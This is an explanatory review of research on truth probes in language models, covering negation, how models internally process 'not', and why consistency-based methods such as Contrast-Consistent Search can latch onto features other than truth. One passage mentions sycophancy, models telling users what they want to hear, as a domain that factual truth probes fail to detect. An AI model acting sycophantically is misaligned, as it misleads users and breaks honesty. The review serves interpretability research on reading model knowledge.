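The loss of accuracy is stronger evidence than the angle. Each probe for city statements was trained on 1,116 examples in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many different directions could have fitted its training data perfectly. Two probes could therefore point in different directions even if the model represented truth the same way in both cases. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the angle, though, because the probes for differently worded requests had very similar directions.

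Poulis and colleagues tested what caused the change. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made almost no difference. Removing "Answer" while keeping the question at the start returned the direction to near the one for bare statements, so the question alone isn't enough to cause the change. Prefixes unrelated to truth, such as "Green table running bright.", also changed the direction when "Answer:" followed the statement, but by less.

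One possible explanation is that after "Answer:" the probe partly detects the reply the model is about to give, whereas a bare statement calls for no reply. This would make studies harder to compare. Laubrock, for example, took activations just before the model's answer, so his fine-tuning results may concern a different direction from the one Poulis and colleagues followed across the model's layers using bare statements.

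Prompting for a judgement sometimes helped probes transfer to new kinds of statement. At layer 25, probes trained on one-step equations such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three sets of city statements (affirmative, negated and joined by "and") without this prompt, and 1.0 with it. Probes trained on two-step equations transferred weakly without the prompt but reached 0.96 with it. In the two Gemma models, probes trained on statements that involve counting gained the most.

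The three sets averaged 0.96, which means the negated set must have scored at least 0.88. So a probe can rank negated statements well without training on any negations or cities, as long as it reads a late enough layer.

### Is t_G a single feature?

Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes t_P because p takes both values. Any other property that stays constant in the training data could hide a similar term. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Bürger whether t_G might combine several features, such as one whose sign depends on whether the statement is in French.

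A change of language could reverse a truth direction in the same way as negation. Suppose the direction that looks like t_G in English is actually u + v, where v changes sign in French. A probe trained on English statements would learn u + v, and its score for a true French statement would be |u|² − |v|². If v were longer than u, the probe would score false French statements above true ones, no matter how many negations its training data included.

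Bürger agreed that this was possible, since no one can test every change in the data, but replied that t_G had already worked under several substantial changes. The probe had learned from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, yet it worked reasonably well on new topics, new types of statement, more realistic scenarios and statements ending in other punctuation. Bürger added that it would take many more tests to be highly confident that t_G is elementary, "if something like that even exists". The later transfer from equations to negated city statements further supports t_G, at least for late layers.

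Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on single statements and tested them on conversations with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B. The probes transferred well to short conversations that ended with a falsehood, but poorly to longer ones in which the falsehood came earlier. TTPD also transferred poorly to the longer conversations.

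This failure doesn't show that t_G is composite. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens probed only the last token, which may contain little information about a falsehood much earlier in the conversation. Transfer improved greatly when they ended the conversation by asking the model to consider whether it contained lies. Asking the model to count letters instead helped less. The model evidently still had access to the information, but a suitable prompt was needed to bring it to the last token.

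*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the objection. It reports truth directions ranging from general ones to ones specific to a single domain. After the later stages of a model's training, probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and vice versa. But training a probe on all the domains together still produced a direction that worked across them. The t_G that researchers extract from simple factual statements may therefore mix a general truth direction with others specific to such statements. More varied training data could cancel the specific parts, just as negations cancel t_P.

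## Does the model itself process negation correctly?

The open models that researchers have studied most closely process negation only partly correctly. In these models, "not" nearly always moves the internal computation in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. A truth probe that reads a middle layer could therefore be right about a negated sentence that the model gets wrong.

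### How often models get negation wrong

Early open models did badly on negated sentences, though not always because of the negation. García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, generated 381,300 sentences, such as "Bills are never part of birds", and asked models whether they were true. LLaMA 65B evidently answered "True" to almost every sentence, whether or not it was negated. It correctly judged 96% of the affirmative sentences based on real facts, but only 3% of the negated ones and 1% of the affirmative sentences that a randomly chosen word had made false.

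LLaMA 30B, the model on which Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed, was less one-sided. But it labelled about 70% of the negated sentences true, whether they were true or false, so its answers contained almost no information about which ones were true. This fits the view that the probes failed because of the model, although a model's activations can hold information that its answers don't reflect. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) reports that other early models did worse than random guessing on most tests of inference with negation.

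A fixed preference for one answer still complicates such tests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Only nine scored above 50% both when the right answer was "yes" and when it was "no".

The same problem affects a result about ethical advice. According to *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open-source models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should not rob the store", but endorsed the affirmative versions only 29% of the time. They may have mostly rejected both versions because they ignored the "not", or because they tended to disagree with any statement.

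Open-ended questions avoid this ambiguity. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built 105,048 pairs such as "What is the capital of India?" and "What is not the capital of India?". The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", and the topics included general knowledge, logic puzzles and images. Among the questions that a model first answered correctly, they measured how often its answer changed under negation:

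| Model | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 39.1% |
| OLMo 3-7B-Instruct | 46.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 62.6% |

The Llama and OLMo figures exclude the image questions. Every unchanged answer was wrong because it repeated the one thing the question ruled out. At least 87% of the changed answers were of the right kind, such as another city.

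But "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an unusual question. Almost any city would be a correct answer, so a person might assume a typing error and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately kept ones that would be odd in ordinary conversation. Some of the repeated answers may therefore be reasonable guesses about what the user meant.

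A model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions can depend on how the negation is worded. Hasan and colleagues asked models whether a conclusion was "incorrect" or "invalid", then whether it was "not correct" or "not valid". With the second wording, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 79% to 18%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 78% to 21%. People often use "Is it not correct that...?" to seek agreement, and Sonnet answered "yes" to 85% of the questions in this form. Much of the drop is probably due to how the models interpreted the question rather than an inability to process "not".

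### The right shift, but the wrong answer

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of six base models with roughly seven billion parameters each. Base models haven't been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so their outputs should be less influenced by guesses about what a user meant.

The test consisted of 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". For each pair, Zhou and colleagues chose one word that correctly completes the affirmative sentence, such as "frog", and one that completes the negated sentence, such as "dog". They counted a model as right if it gave the correct word a higher score than the other.

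They also measured whether "not" moved the scores in the right direction. Suppose "frog" is 50 times as probable as "dog" after the affirmative sentence, but only twice as probable after the negated one. The model still gets the negated sentence wrong, but its preference has shifted towards "dog". The results were:

| Model | Right on affirmative | Right on negated | Preference shifts the right way | Right on negated, late attention disabled |
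|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The shift is a lenient measure because a tiny change counts as much as a large one. But a model that ignored "not" could not shift the right way in more than 95% of pairs. The choice of words doesn't explain the errors, because Llama's accuracy on negated sentences rose only to 54.6% when Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several correct and incorrect words.

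The last column comes from an experiment on the later layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. From a chosen layer onwards, Zhou and colleagues let every head attend only to the current token and the first token, a start marker with no content. The heads could then no longer copy information from the rest of the sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, doing this from layer 17 of 32 raised accuracy on negated sentences by 17 percentage points.

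Some of the later attention heads must therefore have been promoting the un-negated answer. Accuracy on affirmative sentences was already close to normal by the best cut-off layer, so cutting off the later heads reduced it only slightly. The gains are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues picked each model's best layer using the same sentences on which they report the improvement. The models also still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong.

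An accuracy near 50% could have meant that the models were guessing. To check, Zhou and colleagues tested OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training. Accuracy on negated sentences dropped sharply early on, then rose again and levelled off. They take the drop as a sign that the attention heads promoting the un-negated answer may have formed early in training. Even at an early stage, though, "not" shifted the model's preference in the right direction.

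### Suppression and construction

A model could process "An animal that is not an amphibian" in two ways. Under suppression, it raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under construction, it builds a vector that represents "not an amphibian", and this vector raises the scores of suitable animals such as mammals.

The model has to combine "not" with the word that follows, because adding the separate effects of "not" and "amphibian" would not work. "Not" can apply to anything, so by itself it provides no information about which words to promote.

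Zhou and colleagues traced this process in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. By layer 4, a linear classifier applied to the vector over "amphibian" could detect almost perfectly whether the sentence contained "not". In Llama, attention heads around layer 14 then carried the combined information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word. Disabling the heads around that layer sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences.

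Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what these heads contribute. This method shows which words a vector would make more or less likely if the model turned it directly into a prediction. The heads promoted "solid" after "not" and a mention of gas, "America" after "not in Asia", and "inland" after "not located near the ocean", as construction predicts. There was also evidence of suppression, since the heads lowered the scores of "Europe" and "Europeans" when the sentence excluded Europe.

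A second language model then labelled the ten most promoted words at each layer from 10 to 18. In more than 80% of the negated sentences, at least one promoted word was related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". The same procedure detected suppression of the excluded concept in more than 30%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models use both construction and suppression, and that construction contributes more.

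The evidence that both occur is stronger than the evidence for this ranking. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so the labelling model had more chances to find signs of construction. It also labelled only negated sentences, and some of the promoted words might have been promoted without "not" too. The evidence from later layers is even weaker. Zhou and colleagues inspected about 20 sentences by hand and found interpretable features that promoted suitable words in eight of them.

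A study of a much smaller and older model also points to the middle layers. In *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) replaced activations from negated sentences with those from affirmative ones, and found the largest effects in a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12. Their failure rates are less useful because they count it as a failure when a word becomes less likely after "not", even though "France" should become less likely after "Paris is not the capital of".

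### Why confident answers are harder to negate

Yoon and colleagues found that models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it. To explain this, they first looked for the point at which "not" affects the answer.

For each question, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final token's vector without negation from its vector with negation. In Gemma 3-12B, these differences pointed in nearly the same direction for very different questions, with an average cosine of 0.85 to their mean at layer 22. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. Because it is so similar across questions, it probably indicates that the question is negated, without specifying a new answer.

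They then subtracted the signal from the vectors of negated questions that the model had answered acceptably. This raised the share of original answers from 5% to 42% in Gemma 3-12B and from 14% to 40% in Gemma 3-4B. The effect was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B (1% to 12%), and there was no change in Llama 3.1-8B. Yoon and colleagues removed the signal from Llama at layer 24, although its answer scores responded most at layer 13, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference. The evidence that a single direction controls negation is good for the Gemma models but weak for Qwen and Llama.

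In Gemma 3-12B, the signal is followed by three changes:

- Some attention heads pay less attention to "Spain", the word from which the model retrieves "Madrid".
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Some neurons promote particular cities, such as Paris.

The third change is crude, because the neurons tend to promote the same few candidates whatever the original answer was. This often produces a correct answer, such as Paris for "What is not the capital of Spain?". It fails when a promoted candidate is also the answer to be excluded. Yoon and colleagues compared 44 combinations of model and dataset, and in 42 of them the model changed its answer less often in such cases.

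The model's correction for negation also doesn't reliably grow with its confidence in the original answer. Suppose negation reduces that answer's lead over its nearest rival by 5 points. If the lead was 3 points, the model switches to the rival, but if it was 8, the original answer still leads by 3 and the model repeats it.

The negation mechanism was also active in failures, but weaker. When Gemma 3-12B successfully changed its answer, one important head cut the share of its attention on words like "Spain" from 36% to 9%. In failures, the share fell only from 38% to 17%. Yoon and colleagues then doubled the effect of negation on 256 selected neurons for questions on which the model had repeated its answer. This changed 41% of the repeated answers, so at least some failures result from a correction that is too weak.

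The link to confidence is less certain. If confident answers persist under negation because the model retrieves them more strongly, the heads that retrieve the original answer should contribute more to it in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues found no sign of this in the four models they tested, and in Gemma 3-4B these heads contributed less in failures. Alternatively, a model may be more likely to treat "not" as a mistake when the question without it is very familiar.

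Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3-12B on one set of factual questions to make larger changes when its original answer was more confident. On five other datasets, the share of answers that changed rose from 47% to 85%. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers did as well by this measure, but the model then relied on a few stock replies.

### Is the correction too weak, or do later layers undo it?

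Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. agree that models have a working mechanism for negation, but disagree about why models still get negation wrong. Zhou et al. attribute the errors to separate attention heads in later layers, which promote words that usually go together and so override a correct result. Yoon et al. think the mechanism itself is often too weak, or promotes the answer it should exclude.

Both studies included a version of Llama 3.1-8B. Disabling its late attention corrected about a third of its errors on Zhou and colleagues' sentences, so interference can't easily explain the rest. On their own questions, Yoon and colleagues found that removing what five heads contributed from words like "Spain" changed only 3% of the repeated answers, while doubling the effect of negation on selected neurons changed 36%. These results favour a weak correction as the explanation, but Yoon and colleagues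 removed only a small part of the input from five heads, whereas Zhou and colleagues disabled all the later heads. Disabling all the later heads on questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" would be a fairer test.

They also disagree about how models arrive at an alternative. In Gemma 3-12B, doubling the neurons' response made the original answer far less likely and the alternative slightly less likely. Suppressing the original answer therefore accounted for most of the effect, contrary to Zhou and colleagues' ranking.

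The prompts may explain this difference. "Not an amphibian" describes a large group of animals that a model can usefully represent, whereas "not the capital of Spain" excludes only Madrid, which has no natural opposite to construct. Some apparent construction could also be a bias toward certain answers. A model that promotes "America" after both "not in Asia" and "not in Europe" may default to one continent rather than represent each negated phrase.

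### What this means for truth probes

Neither study measured truth readings. Both asked models to supply a missing word or answer, whereas a truth probe scores a complete statement. So it is an inference that a probe could find the right information in a middle layer when the output is wrong. The layers involved are at least consistent with this inference, since the attention that matters most for negation in Llama-3.1-8B is around layer 14, close to where Poulis and colleagues saw reversed probes recover.

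Asking models to judge whole statements gives more direct evidence. Laubrock's probes for negated city statements separated true from false perfectly, but some base models' own answers about the same statements did not. Converted to AUROC, the answers scored about 0.71 in OLMo 2 7B and 0.27 in Apertus 1.5 8B, which tended to rank false negations above true ones. Further training corrected the answers. Even if the probes only reversed an association between city and country, the activations contained enough information to answer correctly.

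*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) negated the question instead of the statement. The researchers asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and trained a linear probe on the final layer just before the reply. The same probe's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.650 when they asked whether the answer was incorrect. The models' own replies to the negated question did little better, at 0.665.

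To recover the judgement, Jang and colleagues compared activations for the same proposed answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly along a few directions, typically eight. They removed the part of the probe's weights that pointed along these directions:

w′ = w − E·Eᵀ·w,

where w holds the original weights and the columns of E are the directions. The new probe scored 0.802 on the negated question, almost as well as a probe trained on that question. This shows that a judgement can survive a negated request, though not that the model correctly combines "not" with a fact.

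The original probe did worst where models had correctly swapped "yes" and "no". It had probably learned partly to detect the upcoming reply, a risk for any probe that reads the last layer just before an answer. Jang and colleagues found that the judgement was already readable in the middle layers and that most of the disruption came later. When a late-layer probe fails on a negated sentence, it is therefore worth testing earlier layers before concluding that the model mishandled the negation.

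A good test should also vary the form of negation, since most of this evidence concerns "not" and a few similar words. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, collected 214 English negation cues, including "unable", "without" and "no longer". They further trained small models to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Training on examples with negative prefixes and suffixes generally improved the models' understanding of negation more than training on examples with single words such as "not". A probe that handles "is not able" may therefore still fail on "is unable".

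## Can logical consistency alone identify what a model takes to be true?

Logical consistency isn't enough to identify a model's representation of truth, because many other features obey the same rules. A probe can assign opposite values to every statement and its negation by detecting the word "not", or by tracking what a character in the text believes. A consistency test can therefore provide evidence against a candidate truth direction but can't confirm one.

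### Training a probe without labels

Training a truth probe on labelled statements limits it to questions that people can answer, and it can learn mistakes in the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which needs no labels. They argued that truth follows consistency rules that few other features in a model are likely to satisfy, so searching for a feature that satisfies them might find truth.

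CCS starts from contrast pairs, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", or a statement and its negation. Call the two members x⁺ and x⁻. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of this loss over all pairs:

L = (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The left-hand part, the consistency loss, is zero when the readings sum to 1. A probe could achieve that by returning 0.5 for everything, so Burns and colleagues added the confidence loss, which is zero only when at least one reading is 0. The confidence loss wouldn't work alone either, because a probe could return 0 for everything. Here is the loss for several pairs of readings:

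| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the CCS training loss is lower when the probe assigns 0.99 and 0.01 to a statement and its negation than when it assigns 0.6 and 0.4, however uncertain the model is. CCS readings are therefore at best useful as true-or-false labels, not as degrees of confidence.

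The last two rows have the same loss, so CCS separates statements into two groups without indicating which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both possible labelings and reported the higher accuracy, which can't be below 50%. They note that the word "and" could, in principle, identify which group is true. If two statements fall into different groups, one of them is false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The group containing the joined statement must therefore be the false one, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

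In its first tests, across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put a series of absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model stayed above 82%. They caution that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the odd format rather than from the model imitating the falsehoods.

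### A detector of "not" gets a perfect score

Consider four probes, each of which detects a different feature perfectly:

| Feature detected | Paris is in France | Paris is not in France | Paris is in Australia | Paris is not in Australia | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Falsehood | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Absence of "not" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Association of city and country | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

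CCS rules out the association between city and country, which many probes trained only on affirmative statements probably detected instead of truth. But it can't distinguish truth from the absence of "not".

To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalize the activations before training by subtracting the average x⁺ activation from each x⁺ and the average x⁻ activation from each x⁻. Suppose that along some direction, true affirmative statements lie at 6 and false ones at 4, while true negated statements lie at −4 and false ones at −6. The averages are 5 and −5, so subtracting them removes the effect of "not" and leaves every true statement at 1 and every false one at −1.

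The example works because "not" shifts every statement by the same amount and because half the statements are true. If 99% of the affirmative statements were true, their average would be 5.98. Subtracting that average would leave the true ones at 0.02, with almost nothing to indicate that they are true.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30b, using their statements about science and companies paired with their negations. The probes consistently achieved a low loss, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%, even with normalization. Results for three layers show why:

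| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average reading, affirmative | Average reading, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

About half the statements of each kind were true, so a truth detector would have averaged about 0.5 on each kind. The probes at layers 56 and 60 had instead learned to detect negation. The probes at layer 52 found some other feature unrelated to truth.

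The probes in the table were small neural networks, which probably made the problem worse. After normalization, a linear probe's score before the sigmoid has the same average for affirmative and negated statements, so it can't cleanly separate them. A neural network can use other differences, such as how widely the activations spread around their average. But Levinstein and Herrmann tried several methods and got similarly poor results, so a linear probe might have found a different wrong feature.

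### Why truth isn't the only consistent feature

Better normalization might remove the effect of "not", but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the difficulty is more general. Take any property P, such as being commonly believed. For any statement x,

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1,

because the second claim is the negation of the first. The readings of a probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" could therefore sum to 1, just as the readings of a truth probe would.

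This example is less natural than it looks, because the probe could satisfy the equation only by applying one criterion to affirmative statements and a different one to negated statements. Suppose x is true but few people believe it. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" in every statement would give 0 to x because few people believe it, and 0 to its negation because the negation is false, so CCS would penalize the probe. "Most people believe this" is a more plausible property for a probe to detect instead of truth, because it gives a statement and its negation opposite readings whenever most people believe one or the other.

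Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved more generally that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any binary feature of a question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. If h is the feature's value, 0 or 1, the probe gives p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The loss is zero because these readings always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0.

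Their second theorem covers probes with intermediate readings. For any chosen set of questions, replace each reading r with 1 − r. A pair of readings of 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and its sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, which misses 1 by the same amount. Farquhar and colleagues also adjust the confidence loss to treat readings near 0 and near 1 alike, so the total loss stays the same. Any probe can therefore be made to give any set of answers without changing this loss.

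The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that they are linear or that training would find them. For example, the number of letters in a question is probably hard to read off a model's activations. Whether CCS finds truth therefore depends on which features the model represents prominently, and the loss guarantees nothing about that.

Adding rules for "and" and "or" would not remove the problem. There are about a million ways to label 20 unrelated statements true or false, and each can be extended without contradiction to every sentence built from those statements with "not", "and" and "or". Only one labelling is correct. Most of the others are arbitrary, but some will match what a particular person believes. Farquhar and colleagues expect capable models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because doing so helps predict what those people write. If someone's beliefs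 are coherent, no logical rule can distinguish them from the truth.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, Burns has replied that a model may contain only a few truth-like features, which researchers could list and examine one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, since a model could have a separate one for each political movement, superstition, culture and famous person.

### The most prominent feature tends to win

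Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distractions to its inputs. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of its probes distinguished the two words with 100% accuracy.

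They then replaced the random word with an opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the proposed answer, so this result doesn't prove that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs.

Another experiment avoided that ambiguity by not stating Alice's opinion. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, although they were accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights. Probes trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the correct answers could still be read from the activations.

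Other evidence suggests that the consistency rule contributes little to CCS's successes. Burns and colleagues tried a simpler method that ignores the rule and uses the direction along which the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, about one percentage point below CCS's.

Schouten and Bloem removed each part of the CCS loss in turn on Llama-2-7B, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy was between 60% and 70% with only the consistency loss, and between 81% and 100% with only the confidence loss. They explain that if activations barely vary along a direction, the readings for a statement and its negation are both close to 0.5, so they sum to about 1 whatever the direction represents. The confidence loss favours directions with more variation, and in these datasets truth was often one of them.

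The direction that tracks truth isn't always the most consistent one. On a set of questions about causes and effects, Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction, relative to how much the activations varied, tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second most consistent direction predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Listing several candidate directions can therefore sometimes reveal a truth direction that CCS would miss because it returns only one.

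*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a similar point about normalization. Removing the most prominent difference between x⁺ and x⁻ exposes the next most prominent one, which may not be knowledge. The paper proposes grouping similar contrast pairs and normalizing each group separately. This should remove an unwanted feature like "Banana", but only if that feature defines the groups, so that all the prompts with the word are together.

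### Do richer constraints help?

More rules do eliminate some impostors. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs*, trained a small neural network to choose among several solutions that a model had written to the same problem. They attached "This is a true answer" or "This is a false answer" to each solution and imposed three rules:

- The two versions of a solution should get opposite readings.
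- Solutions that reach the same answer should get the same reading.
- Exactly one of the different answers should be correct.

The last rule rules out a probe that only detects the label "true", the equivalent of a "not" detector. If there are four different answers, a probe that gives 1 to everything labelled "true" produces scores that sum to 4, but the rule requires them to sum to 1. When Wang and colleagues dropped this rule, their probe drifted towards scoring answers that way. On school maths problems, choosing the answer with the highest-scoring solution was right 50.4% of the time with all three rules and 38.1% without the last one.

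That improvement came from layer 20 of Mistral-7B. At the other four layers tested, the full set of rules gave only 32% to 39% accuracy. Adding up the scores for each answer was much more stable, at 52% to 53%. Adding scores also favors answers that the model produces often, but it still beat a majority vote, which was right 43.8% of the time. However, "the answer Alice would give" also satisfies all three rules.

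Another approach supplements logic with a different kind of evidence. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, searched for a set of labels that contained few contradictions and that the model could predict from one another. To score a set of labels D, they used

U(D) = α·P(D) − I(D),

where P(D) measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels they found. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, this gave an accuracy of 90.9%, close to the 92.0% from training on correct labels and far above the 63.0% from CCS. The comparison somewhat flatters their scoring rule, because CCS trained only a linear probe and left the model unchanged.

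Wen and colleagues attribute most of their success to mutual predictability. Dropping the logical rule made a moderate difference on the questions about misconceptions. But the rule was essential on a task that compared two responses to a user, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label. Their method also failed when the desired concept wasn't prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun.

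*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested CCS and several alternatives under harder conditions. Some datasets contained a feature more prominent than truth, some consisted almost entirely of correct or safe examples, and some included political claims with no factual answer. No method was reliable in any of these conditions. For example, when asked about the factual accuracy of political statements, most methods tended to pick out the speaker's political leaning instead.

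Canavan and colleagues also combined unsupervised methods with labels from a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers. The easy labels were meant to exclude irrelevant features, while the unlabelled examples kept the probe relevant to the harder task. Adding the easy labels sometimes helped, as did combining several unsupervised probes, but neither method solved the problem.

### Coherent readings can be coherently wrong

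Consistency rules can also be used to check a finished probe. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied CCS to pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement, which gives four readings per pair.

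Write s for the safe statement and h for the harmful one. Their Polar Consistency score compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

PC = ±½[(p(s, yes) − p(h, no))² + (p(s, no) − p(h, yes))²].

The sign is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions favour different statements, and the ideal is a small positive value. Their Contradiction Index rises when a probe accepts or rejects both statements:

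CI = p(s, yes)·p(h, yes) + p(s, no)·p(h, no).

Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the scores with made-up readings, shown in the first two rows below. The last row adds a probe that always returns 0.5:

| Probe | p(s, yes) | p(s, no) | p(h, yes) | p(h, no) | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
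| Always returns 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

The probes in the first two rows disagree completely about which statement to accept, yet their coherence scores are almost the same.

Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the two scores by an average of 0.274 and 0.322. Switching between direct negations and a mixed set that included looser opposites changed them by only 0.030 and 0.073. This suggests the scores depend on the meaning of "not" as well as on the presence of an extra word. Fine-tuned models were generally more coherent than their original versions.

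But the coherence was modest. Among the larger models' results with at least 75% accuracy at separating harmful from safe statements, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not far below the 0.50 that a probe would score by always returning 0.5. The probes may also have detected how socially acceptable a statement was, since harmful and safe are not the same as false and true.

### What a consistency test can rule out

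A set of readings must be coherent to represent what a model takes to be true, but coherence isn't sufficient. If a probe regularly labels both a statement and its negation true, its readings can't all accurately reflect a consistent judgement. The model may have a better direction that the probe missed, or it may have no consistent judgement to find.

Passing a consistency test is weaker evidence than failing one, especially if the probe was trained to pass. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, so finding this pattern afterwards shows only that the training worked. A fairer test would use a rule the probe wasn't trained on, such as the entailment from "poodle" to "dog".

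Even a few labels can help choose among the remaining candidates. The most useful labels are for statements where truth differs from the other candidates, such as a false claim that Alice endorses or a true statement containing "not". Labelling more statements that are true, affirmative and widely believed wouldn't help distinguish these features.

A causal test can show whether the model uses the feature that a probe detects. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and come entirely from the uncle, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares based on his own forecasts. A probe can likewise get accurate answers from a feature that the model doesn't use. Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction, as Marks and Tegmark did, can reveal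 this. But a model predicting Alice's answers will use a representation of Alice's opinion, so the test also has to include prompts where the model's task is to answer correctly and Alice is wrong.

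## Do truth readings respect conjunction, disjunction and entailment?

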